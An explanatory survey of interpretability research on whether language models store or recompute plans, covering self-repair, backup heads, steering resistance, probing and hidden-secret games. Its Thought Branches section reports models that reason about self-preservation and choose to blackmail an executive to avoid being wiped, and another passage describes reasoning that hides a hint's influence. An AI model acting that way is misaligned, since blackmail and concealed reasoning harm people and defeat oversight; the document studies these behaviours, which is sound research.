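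The same method could show what carries the effect in Zhu and Zhu's answer-format tasks:

1. Researchers would let the steered model write its reasoning and stop it before the final line.
2. They would restore the original keys and values at the edited prompt token. If the model now returned to its usual format, it must still have needed to read that token.
3. If the steered format remained, they would also recompute the states of the reasoning from the same words, with the unedited prompt. A return to the usual format at this point would mean that copies in the reasoning had been enough to preserve the effect. If the steered format still remained, the words alone would be enough.

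## Do models repair, resist or re-derive what was edited?

If researchers delete every trace of "fright" from the newline's activations and the couplet still ends in "night", later layers may have made up for the deletion while the network was computing a single token. The model may also have started the line in another direction and returned to the rhyme as it wrote, or it may have found the same rhyme again because "fright" is still in the prompt. Researchers have studied all of these processes, mostly outside poetry, and call them self-repair, resistance to steering and resilience. Much of the evidence has a simpler explanation than these names suggest, and doesn't require the model to notice the damage and respond to it.

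### How much of a lost effect comes back

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They removed one attention layer or MLP at a time by replacing its output at the last position of the prompt with its output on each of 15 other prompts. They then measured how much the score of the model's preferred next word changed.

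They compared this change with the layer's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the score without passing through any later layer. If a component adds the vector $c$ at the last position, its direct effect on the word $w$ is

$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{u_w \cdot c}{S},$$

where $u_w$ is the fixed vector for that word. $S$ is a scaling factor: before it scores the words, the network divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length.

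Removing a layer should cost at least its direct effect, and more if later layers depended on its output. In most layers, it cost less. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

In their example, an attention head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word. Replacing its output with an unrelated one reduces this contribution to about zero, so $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is $-0.5$. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, which means the rest of the network has made up three fifths of the loss.

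Compensation was strongest in the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Often one later attention layer contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some later MLPs that had been lowering the preferred word's score also lowered it less. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from these MLPs. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, teaches models to compensate. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so its compensation must have another cause.

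Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They found self-repair in many later layers of several model families. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the network compensated for almost none of the loss, and sometimes the correct word scored higher without the head than with it. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

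### Compensation without a response to damage

In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although no attention head or MLP comes after them. The only thing left that could compensate was the scaling factor. Removing a head often shortens the final vector, so the network divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything else in the vector counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the score when only the scaling responds:

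$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct word has a score of 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale would offset more than half of the 0.5 loss, even if no other component changed its output.

This scaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to limit each token's value to between 0% and 100%. The share also depends on how researchers remove the head. Setting the head's output to zero changes the length of the final vector more than substituting a typical output does, and can even raise the correct word's score when the head had been helping that word.

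Erasure can also look like self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron reads that signal and subtracts 0.7, leaving 0.3. If researchers remove the head, the neuron has nothing to subtract from, so the score falls by only 0.3. The formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, although the neuron has only stopped subtracting. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons per token often account for much of the compensation in the last MLP. In Llama-7B, the strongest neuron compensated for at least 10% of the tested head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons compensate varies with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest for more than 16% of the tokens.

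Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation works like this. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply removing this signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (the neuron's normal value) through 0 (halfway) to −1 (its value for the opposite statement). They then measured the contribution $E$ of individual neurons and other small units in later layers. If a unit switches on only when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions followed straight lines:

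$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units the signal could reach. It was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well. The units therefore seem to respond to the signal in the same way with or without interference. The lines flatten, however, outside the signal's natural range. The proportions also may not hold for the whole network, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units that directly promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

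The scaling factor explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This is far below the share Rushing and Nanda found, perhaps because changing one or two neurons barely affects the length of the final vector.

### Backup heads

Some attention heads take over a job when the heads that normally do it are removed. In the standard example, GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and three heads copy "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct name normally scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and that removing all three heads changes this gap by only 0.28. Eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, make up for the loss. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

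Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring the effect of removing each head with and without the three main heads present. Removing a backup has a much larger effect when the main heads are missing. Ranking heads by this increase separated the known backups from other heads far better than any measure taken on the intact network. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method no longer found these backups, so the compensation depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the network performs. They also removed the main heads while keeping the outputs of the heads their method had selected fixed at their original values. The correct name's lead then fell sharply, which confirms that the selected heads produce much of the recovery.

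This is compatible with the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found, although the two seem to conflict. An invented unit with $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$ contributes nothing in the intact network, where $\lambda = 1$, so it looks dormant. When the signal is removed, the unit contributes 1, although its response has followed the same line throughout. Gong and colleagues compare only two states, signal present and signal removed, so their method cannot distinguish a line from a switch. Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads they could test in the same GPT-2 circuit follow a line, and all seven slopes are negative.

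Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative reason for models to have backup heads. Many layers may refine a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. If the next word should be a name and no head has supplied one, later heads can still detect that a name is needed, and one of them may supply it. In other text, the backup heads in GPT-2 small do copy names even when the main heads are intact. But Rushing and Nanda also mention evidence against the idea. For example, heads that record the previous token do not seem to have backups.

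### Small edits that later layers absorb

Other experiments add a disturbance and follow it up through the layers at the same position. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes gradually changing the activation after the first layer from one prompt's to another's. The output hardly changes for a while, then switches as the activation crosses a boundary. The boundaries become sharper with training and model size, and randomly initialised networks have none.

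These plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) therefore disturbs the residual stream at layer 2 by default and measures the response in the second-to-last layer. It turns the activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length, so length cannot explain the result.

In the April 2026 paper on small models, Jacopin edited facts by adding the difference between a model's activations for two subjects, such as France and Germany. When the edit was smaller than about 1.2 times the distance between the two activations, the model absorbed it, and the residual stream returned to its original course within one or two layers. Jacopin puts the absorption at 81% in Llama 3.2 1B and 92% in Gemma 2 2B. Larger edits could change the answer, in one case from "Paris" to "Berlin"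 with a probability of 39%.

Jacopin found no such threshold for rhyme. Attention changed roughly in proportion to the strength of the injected rhyme features, up to about 15 times the unit strength. Jacopin concludes that facts and rhymes work in fundamentally different ways, but the two tests are not directly comparable. The factual test added a difference between activations and tracked the residual stream, whereas the rhyme test injected transcoder features and tracked attention weights.

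An edit can also fail because it comes too late for the model to use it, and this looks like absorption. Jacopin also replaced Llama's activations at the words that name the subject of a fact. This changed 22.5% of predictions when the edit covered the first four layers, 17.6% in layers 9 to 12, and none of 596 in the last four. By those last layers, the last position has probably already read what it needs about the subject, so the zero does not mean that the model corrected the edit.

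*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) finds that, over the layers after a vector is injected, the disturbed residual stream becomes more similar in direction to the undisturbed one, and the component along the injected vector shrinks exponentially. The greater similarity alone would be weak evidence of repair, because every layer adds to the stream, so a fixed disturbance becomes a smaller part of it. The shrinking component is better evidence, because later layers must have written in the opposite direction to cancel it. This happens within one position, where the edit could have carried over, whereas Sun and colleagues measured a "reset" between neighbouring tokens.

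An edit may disappear along its original direction because a later layer has converted it into something else. For example, an MLP could take in the sound "-ear", add a signal for "appear" and cancel the sound. The measured edit would then be gone, but its effect on the output would remain. To find out whether an absorbed edit has lost its influence, researchers also have to measure the output or what other positions read.

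Later layers can absorb an edit to the newline, but this matters only if it happens before later positions read the newline. For example, if researchers insert a weak rhyme signal at layer 20 and other layers cancel it by layer 22, the signal is gone before it reaches the heads in layer 30 that would carry it to the end of the line. The edit then fails even though the model normally keeps a rhyme at the newline. Patching the newline in every layer avoids this problem.

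### Steered models that start again

A model can also recover in the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them towards unrelated topics. They did this by amplifying one feature from a sparse autoencoder at every generated token. In one example, they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions as it answered a question about probability. The model began to explain standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability while the steering continued. The new answer was much better but still mentioned Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

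Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts wherever the text explicitly restarted, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the strength of each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 on average. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. The last attempt was better than the first in about half of these, or 3.8% of all responses. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B, at most 1.2% of responses contained a restart and fewer than 1% contained a successful one. None of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering.

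McKenzie and colleagues looked for features related to these corrections by comparing Llama 3.3 70B's activity on answers that matched their questions with its activity on shuffled answers. They selected 26 features and set them to zero during steering.

| Llama 3.3 70B, steered off topic | Responses with a restart | Responses that restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
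| 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Prompt tells the model to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing the selected features reduced restarts by about 25%, while removing random features with similar activity did not. The features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts occur without them. About half of the features were no more active on mismatched answers than on matching ones, and some were less active, so they are not simply detectors of irrelevant text. On 20 new questions, removing all 26 features reduced successful corrections from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from 12 to 9 out of about 240 responses in each condition. This difference is too small to confirm the effect.

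Reading text that does not fit the question is enough to make the model start again, even if it does not detect the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered, off-topic responses and had the same model continue them without steering. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections improved the answer. Continued steering makes recovery harder. In a matched set where steering continued, the model corrected itself in only 2% to 3% of cases, and only about half of those corrections improved the answer.

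The model may also resist the steering after it has corrected itself, but this is less certain. In 447 successful episodes, the text after the correction scored 54.5 for relevance. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model an equally long passage of relevant text to continue, the continuation scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 without such a passage. They conclude that recent relevant text explains about half of the improvement. However, they selected the 447 episodes because the answers improved, and did not select the continuations by outcome. That selection alone would raise the 54.5 score, so the unexplained share of the improvement may be less than half.

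Because only explicit restarts count as recovery, a model that drifts back to the question without saying "wait" is scored as not recovering, so the difference between Llama 3.3 70B and the others may partly be a difference in how they write. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made restarts more common but no more likely to succeed, which supports this concern. McKenzie and colleagues also tried a judge that looked for gradual recovery, but it was unreliable. A human gave an average of 3.3 to responses that the judge rated at least 8 out of 10. The steering also entered Llama 3.3 70B earlier, about 41% of the way up the network compared with about 60% in the three smallest models, so the large model had more layers in which to process the edit.

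A line of verse usually has no room for an explicit correction. Instead, a model could start writing towards "appear", condition on both its own words and "fright", and still end the line in "night". A count of final rhymes would record this as a failed edit, even though the edit had changed the first half of the line.

### When a deleted sentence comes back

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) edited text rather than activations. They gave reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, a scenario in which a company is about to wipe an AI assistant. The assistant's emails reveal that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. For each of four models, the researchers took 20 passages of reasoning that ended in blackmail and tested the effect of removing individual sentences.

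To measure what they call resilience, they repeat a simple procedure:

1. They delete a sentence and everything after it, and let the model write a new continuation.
2. They find the sentence in the continuation whose meaning is closest to the deleted one.
3. If the two are more similar than a set threshold, they delete the new sentence as well and continue from there.

The score is the number of rounds before the content stops coming back. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind of sentence. Statements of a plan, such as a plan to email Kyle and threaten him with exposure, were harder to remove.

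Macar and colleagues also measured how much the outcome changes when the content stays away. Let $A$ be the model's final action, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and let $S_i$ be the deleted sentence. The measure compares two distributions of actions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\,p(A \mid \text{nothing similar to } S_i \text{ from } i \text{ onward})\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i \text{ present})\right].$$

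This measure is zero if the distributions are the same. It was only about 0.001 to 0.003 for self-preservation statements and higher for plans. Macar and colleagues infer that the plans affect the decision and that the self-preservation statements are mostly rationalisation.

The low figure for self-preservation is informative, but the higher one for plans is harder to interpret. The first distribution includes only continuations in which nothing like the plan ever appears. A continuation that never mentions threatening Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat, no matter why the model left the idea out. The measure therefore partly selects for the outcome and cannot isolate the effect of deleting one sentence.

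Inserted sentences often had little lasting effect. When Macar and colleagues added handwritten expressions of doubt or ethical concern to the blackmail reasoning, the model continued as if the additions were not there in about a quarter of cases. In 65% of cases it changed its plan in the text that immediately followed, compared with 67% when the model had produced the same kind of sentence itself at that point. But the handwritten sentences hardly changed how often the model finally chose blackmail, whereas its own sentences reduced blackmail by up to 100%. Many of the changes after a handwritten sentence must therefore have been temporary or have replaced one harmful plan with another.

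If a plan returns after deletion, the model cannot have recovered it from the deleted words or the activations at their positions, because both are gone. But the activations at all earlier positions are unchanged, since later words never affect them. The model may have chosen blackmail while reading the emails and stored that choice in those activations. Or it may work out from the emails, each time it needs a plan, that Kyle is open to pressure. The sentence would return in both cases, so we can't tell from its return whether the plan was stored or recomputed.

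Text can also preserve an influence after its source is removed. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They chose 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then added more and more of each to the same question with the hint removed. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it saw more of the reasoning, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The new prompt never contained the hint, so this effect came entirely from the reasoning text.

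### Was the plan recomputed all along?

A rhyme that survives an edit at the newline shows at most that the edited state was not the only route to the output. The model may still have relied on the newline in the unedited run, rather than working the rhyme out from "fright". In GPT-2 small, heads that contribute little to an ordinary run supply much of the answer once the main heads are removed. A researcher who studied only the damaged network would mistake these backups for the normal mechanism. If the apparent recovery comes from erasure, there may be no other route, because the loss was always smaller than the direct effect suggested.

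The kind of edit matters too. Deleting a rhyme leaves a gap that a backup might fill, whereas replacing it gives later positions a different rhyme to use. If Rushing and Nanda's idea about drafts is right, an inserted rhyme may leave no gap for a backup to fill. This could explain why Gemma-3-27B usually used the rhyme patched in at the newline instead of returning to the source word's rhyme.

The comparison that Gong and colleagues use for heads could help with rhyme. Researchers would remove the rhyme information at "fright" twice, once with the newline's copy intact and once with that copy removed as well, and measure how far the score of "night" falls each time. The words before it would stay fixed, so that the model could not recover by writing a different line. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

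| How the model normally gets the rhyme | Fall when the newline's copy is intact | Fall when the newline's copy is also gone |
|---|---|---|
| From the source word only | 4 | 4 |
| From the newline, with the source word as a backup | 0 | 4 |
| From both, which simply add up | 2 | 2 |

Counting rhymes would not distinguish the last two cases, because either route alone may give "night" enough of a lead. Maar and colleagues measured rhyming rates when they blocked attention in Gemma-3-27B, so their results cannot show whether the source word is a backup or a regular contributor in that model.

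## Are plans for whole answers held in the same way?

The experiments on couplets are easier to interpret because researchers know which word sets the rhyme and where the rhyme should appear. In most responses, features such as the length of an explanation, the animal in a story or the answer after a passage of reasoning can depend on the whole prompt, so a model could derive the same information again from many places.

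### What probes can read before the response begins

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to predict six properties of a response from the activations that produce its first token.

| Property | What the model has to do | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Follow an ordinary instruction | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a mathematics problem step by step | Number of steps |
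| Character | Continue a story with a new animal | Which of four animals appears |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose | Which of five options it chooses |
| Answer confidence | Analyse a difficult question, then choose | Whether the choice is correct |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then agree or disagree | Whether the verdict matches the truth |

Dong and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with their base versions, using greedy decoding throughout. Their probes are small neural networks with one hidden layer, which can detect more complicated patterns than Ma and Rui's linear probes. The predicted length and number of steps correlated strongly with the actual values in the instruction-tuned models, and less strongly in the base models. For the other four properties, the probes did better than chance in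 both kinds of model. They also kept some of their accuracy on prompts from a different collection, for example when trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan at least part of the response as soon as they have read the prompt. But many of these properties follow from the prompt in ways that don't require a plan. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for the name of a capital city, so a probe can predict length from the kind of request. "Answer confidence" actually measures whether the model gets the question right, which a probe could predict from the question's difficulty. A useful test would be to have a separate model predict the same properties from the text of the prompt alone. If it did equally well, the probes' accuracy would be weak evidence of plans in the original model.

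When Dong and colleagues asked the models themselves to estimate the length of their answers in tokens, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real length, and most of the instruction-tuned models did only slightly better. Dong and colleagues infer that models encode more about their plans than they can report. But the result would be just as likely if the activations represented the kind of request and the probe had learned how long such answers usually are.

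Dong and colleagues also followed two of the properties, the choice of animal and answer confidence, through the response. Probe accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They describe this as an initial plan, then more local writing, then a final phase in which the text makes the outcome clearer. However, they seem to have used the probes they trained on the prompt, so the drop may only mean that the information takes a different form at later positions.

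Even a real drop would not be evidence against a stored plan. If the model had stored "fox" at the end of the prompt, the position just before the animal's name could read it from there, so the positions in the middle of the sentence would not need a copy.

### Replacing the end of the prompt

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and then tested whether the model uses the information the probe finds. They gave each model 1,000 opening sentences from children's stories and asked it to add a sentence that introduces a new animal. For each model, they kept the stories, usually 600 or more, in which it introduced one of its four most common animals. In Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probes reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. (F1 combines the share of each animal's cases that a probe identifies with the share of its predictions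 of that animal that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) The scores were near 0.6 in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and below 0.5 in the other Qwen3 models.

For the intervention, they paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They then replaced the activations at the first prompt's last token in every layer with those from the second prompt. In all the models they tested, the second prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The animal changed at all in fewer than 30% of cases.

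The patch covered every layer, so it can't have missed the right direction or depth at that position. If the model had kept its choice only at the last token, the second animal should have appeared far more often. By comparison, a patch at the newline in Gemma-3-27B redirected two thirds of the rhymes. Some of the changes Hanna and Ameisen saw may have come from the text the model had already written, because the patch forces it to begin its sentence with the first token from the other run.

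The experiment does not rule out a plan stored elsewhere in the prompt, or copies at several positions. The model can also still use the opening of the story to choose an animal. If the story is set in a forest, the model might arrive at a fox each time it recomputes its choice, and a probe at the end of the prompt could be detecting the forest setting rather than a plan.

Hanna and Ameisen have another reason to doubt that the model plans the animal. In one example, the model writes "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many animals can be small and curious, so the words before "fox" do little to prepare for it. This is an argument against backward planning, but a model could still choose an animal early and write a sentence that would suit several.

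### Why success at every position would not settle it

Even if a better probe could read "fox" at every position from the end of the prompt to the word itself, we couldn't tell from that alone whether the model was maintaining a plan or working out the animal again each time.

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_{<t}$ the text written before position $t$, and $a_t$ the animal that the probe reads there. If the model chooses once, at position 0, and later positions copy the choice, then

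$$a_0 = f(x), \qquad a_t = a_0 \ \text{ for } t > 0.$$

If it derives the animal again at each position, then

$$a_t = f(x, y_{<t}).$$

Both equations give "fox" at every position as long as the new words don't change the choice. They differ only after an intervention, such as when researchers change $a_0$ to "owl" without changing the text. The first equation then gives "owl" at every later position, while the second still gives "fox".

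The text has to stay the same in this test, because if the edit makes the model write "hooting", a model that recomputes its choice will also arrive at "owl". Text causes a similar problem for probes in unedited runs. The words reveal more about the outcome as the response goes on, so a probe that becomes more accurate towards the end may be detecting either a plan or information from the text so far.

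### A stored limit and a running count

Researchers have worked out much more of the mechanism for line breaks. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width, such as an old email with lines of at most 50 characters. The text doesn't state the limit, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines, keep track of how long the current line is and decide whether the next word will fit. With widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

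The mechanism has roughly four parts:

1. At each newline, features represent the length of the line that has just ended.
2. At each token of the current line, attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the line contains so far.
3. Other heads compare the two numbers. The count shapes the query and the width shapes the key, so a head attends strongly to an earlier newline when the count is a little below the width. Different heads respond at different distances from the limit, and together they indicate how many characters remain.
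4. Late in the network, the model combines this number with the length of the word it is about to write. If the word is too long, the model predicts a newline instead.

In the main example, the line has 42 characters, the limit is 50 and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, the word needs ten characters and only eight remain, so the model breaks the line. In symbols, with a count $c_t$, a width $k$ and a next word of length $\ell$, it should break the line when

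$$c_t + \ell > k.$$

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the count. They found that the count lies mostly within six dimensions of the residual stream. Removing these dimensions in an early layer made predictions much worse only where a newline was due. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the count at the last two tokens with the average activation for other counts changed whether the model broke the line.

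The line width fits the definition of stored information, because the model computes it at the newlines and later positions read it there. Like the sound of "fright", it is a fact about earlier text that constrains later text. The model largely recomputes the count, however, at each token. Five heads in the first layer produce an estimate that accounts for about 93% of the variation in the true count. Heads in that layer can read only the initial codes of the tokens, before any position has computed a count, so they can't produce this estimate by reading the count at the previous token and adding the length of the new one.

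These heads seem to use a rule of thumb to estimate how many characters are in the current line. Each one attends to the last newline for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens, so its attention pattern indicates roughly how many tokens ago the line began. The head converts that number into characters at an average of about four per token and corrects for unusually long or short words. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate, partly by using the first layer's output. The model therefore recomputes the count at every token, largely from the text.

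The model decides to break the line only at the last moment, but to do so it has to represent "aluminum", a word it has not yet written, and find that it won't fit. The larger Qwen3 models similarly represent "accountant" before they write "an". In both cases, the model plans one word beyond the next token.

A request such as "answer in about 100 words" might work in a similar way, although that is speculation. The requested length would stay in the prompt, and the model would estimate its progress at each token and start to conclude as it neared that length. A probe at the end of the prompt could then accurately predict the response's length even though the model had planned none of the content.

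### When a program loses a later token

Code offers more definite targets than prose because a correct program often needs a particular symbol. Nainani and colleagues searched for plans in Gemma 2 2B's solutions to 60 short Python problems, under the same strict conditions as their test of the carrot couplet. They classified the instruction-tuned model as planning in 13 problems, improvising in 11, and doing neither clearly in the other 36. In some of those 36, the supposedly planned token was already in the prompt, or the edit turned the output into nonsense.

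Besides the program that sorts pairs by their second element, they describe two clear cases. One task was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. A feature that promotes "sort" was active just before the model began the body of the program. When the researchers suppressed it, the model started with `max_num =` instead of `digits`, never sorted the list and failed the tests. In the other task, the model had to compute a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid. It normally wrote the formula

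$$\frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6}.$$

Suppressing features for the "2" in $n+2$ made it write a recursive program without a "2", which also failed.

These edits change a later token, but they may do so only by changing the text before it. One of the conditions is that the edit must change the next token. In the sorting example, the model normally writes a comma after `sorted(marks` and then specifies the second element with the index 1. With the feature suppressed, it writes a closing bracket instead. This completes the call to `sorted`, so there is no longer a natural place for the "1", whatever the activations contain. To test this, researchers could put the comma back while keeping the feature suppressed. If the "1" returned, that would suggest the edit had removed it by replacing the comma with a bracket.

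The tetrahedral example has a further problem. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find", token 18 of the prompt. This token comes directly after a standard introduction and the words "Write a function to", before the prompt specifies what to find. Later words cannot affect activations at earlier positions, so the activation at "find" cannot contain a plan for a formula about tetrahedral numbers. The feature may still affect the output, perhaps because later positions use it in some general way.

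Nainani and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model with its base version. The base model solved all 11 of the problems classified as improvisation but only 7 of the 13 classified as planning. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that belongs to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature led it to the right answer. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning helps a model choose between competing plans rather than creating the ability to plan. But the base model may have done worse on the planning problems because they were harder.

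### A number that nobody has written down

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a model playing the first role does not choose an object at the start. It produces each answer to fit the previous ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last response, the model will sometimes name a different object. In their view, this could not happen if the model had already chosen one.

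Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a measurement. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After a standard acknowledgement, they asked in separate trials whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials per number. If a model has a number in mind and answers honestly, the probabilities of "yes" must add up to one:

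$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"Is it } i\text{?"}) = 1.$$

For 11 of the 17 models, which are now old, the sum was at most 0.05. They said "no" to almost everything.

A sum near one doesn't prove that a model has chosen a number. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.09 with ten numbers to choose from, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty, so its score with ten was probably a coincidence. A low sum might only reflect a general tendency to answer "no". Huang and colleagues also have to assume that the models answer honestly.

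They also played a longer game, in which they asked the model to think of an object and answer questions about properties such as its size, weight and hardness. GPT-4o contradicted itself after 75 questions on average and completed 250 questions without a contradiction in only 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stored object. But when they told the model at every step which object to use, it still contradicted itself in 79% of games. Most of the contradictions must therefore have another cause, such as mistakes in comparing objects.

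Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested for a hidden choice in games where the model was supposed to think of a word and the player guessed letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether its word was the revealed one or another that fitted the letters so far, naming one candidate at a time. A model passes if it confirms the revealed word and rejects the rest. The table shows how often four models passed in 50 games each.

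| Model | Conversation only | All hidden reasoning kept | Short private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

All four models can write reasoning before each reply. In the first column, the program deleted that reasoning after every turn, including any secret word the model had written there. In the other two, the model could read its earlier reasoning or a short set of notes. Having the secret written where the model could reread it made the difference. In the successful games, text that the player could not see carried the secret from turn to turn.

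### How a model can seem to have a secret

Playing a number-guessing game with perfect consistency would not show that the model had chosen the number in advance. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) demonstrate this in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* with Bulls and Cows. The host thinks of a number with five different digits and, after each guess, reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but in the wrong place.

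One simulated host had no secret number. For each guess, it picked a number at random from those that fit all its previous answers and replied as if that were the secret. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against a host that fixed a number at the start. The two kinds of game have the same distribution of outcomes, so a player cannot tell them apart. The host with no secret recomputes everything from the text without error.

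Ignoring previous answers even occasionally can soon lead to contradictions. A host that ignored its previous answers had contradicted itself by the fifth turn in 79% of games. A host that took them into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games.

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number-guessing games against ChatGPT Voice. In each game, ChatGPT said it had picked a number, then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the program guessed 73685, ChatGPT replied that just two digits were correct. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT gave one in four of the five games, but each number contradicted at least four of its answers. In the remaining game, it said it had forgotten.

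Under the paper's simple model of errors, the games best fit a host whose answers take its earlier ones into account on about 30% of turns, though five games allow only a rough estimate. ChatGPT evidently had no secret it could use, and it was also bad at working out from the conversation what it should say.

### What repeated sampling can show about commitment

Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof that a model restricted to the visible conversation cannot both keep a secret and answer consistently with it. Suppose "jazz" and "fuzzy" both fit the conversation so far, and the player's next guess requires a different reply for each word. The model's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so it cannot be right for both.

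The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word, so it rules out a secret that varies between games with identical text, but not one that the text determines. For example, a model might always choose "jazz" after a particular opening message. Its replies would be consistent, and the player still couldn't tell which word it had chosen.

For the same reason, Kocakir and Ugurdag go too far when they conclude that an unwritten decision leaves no trace in the key-value cache. If the network always computes "7" when it processes the instruction to think of a number, the cache can contain a representation of 7 that later positions use. Their conclusion is correct for a decision that depends on chance.

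*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a clean version of the sampling test. The model has to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". The program always picks the most probable token until the final question, so the text and activations are the same in every game. It then samples the final answer at random. If the answers differ between games, the difference must come from that last step, so no game can have had its own number before then.

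If the model gives different answers when the same conversation is sampled repeatedly, the conversation up to the question does not fix the number, but the activations may still contain a preference. For example, a model that answers "7" in 80% of cases may have represented 7 since the first turn, with random sampling sometimes producing a different answer.

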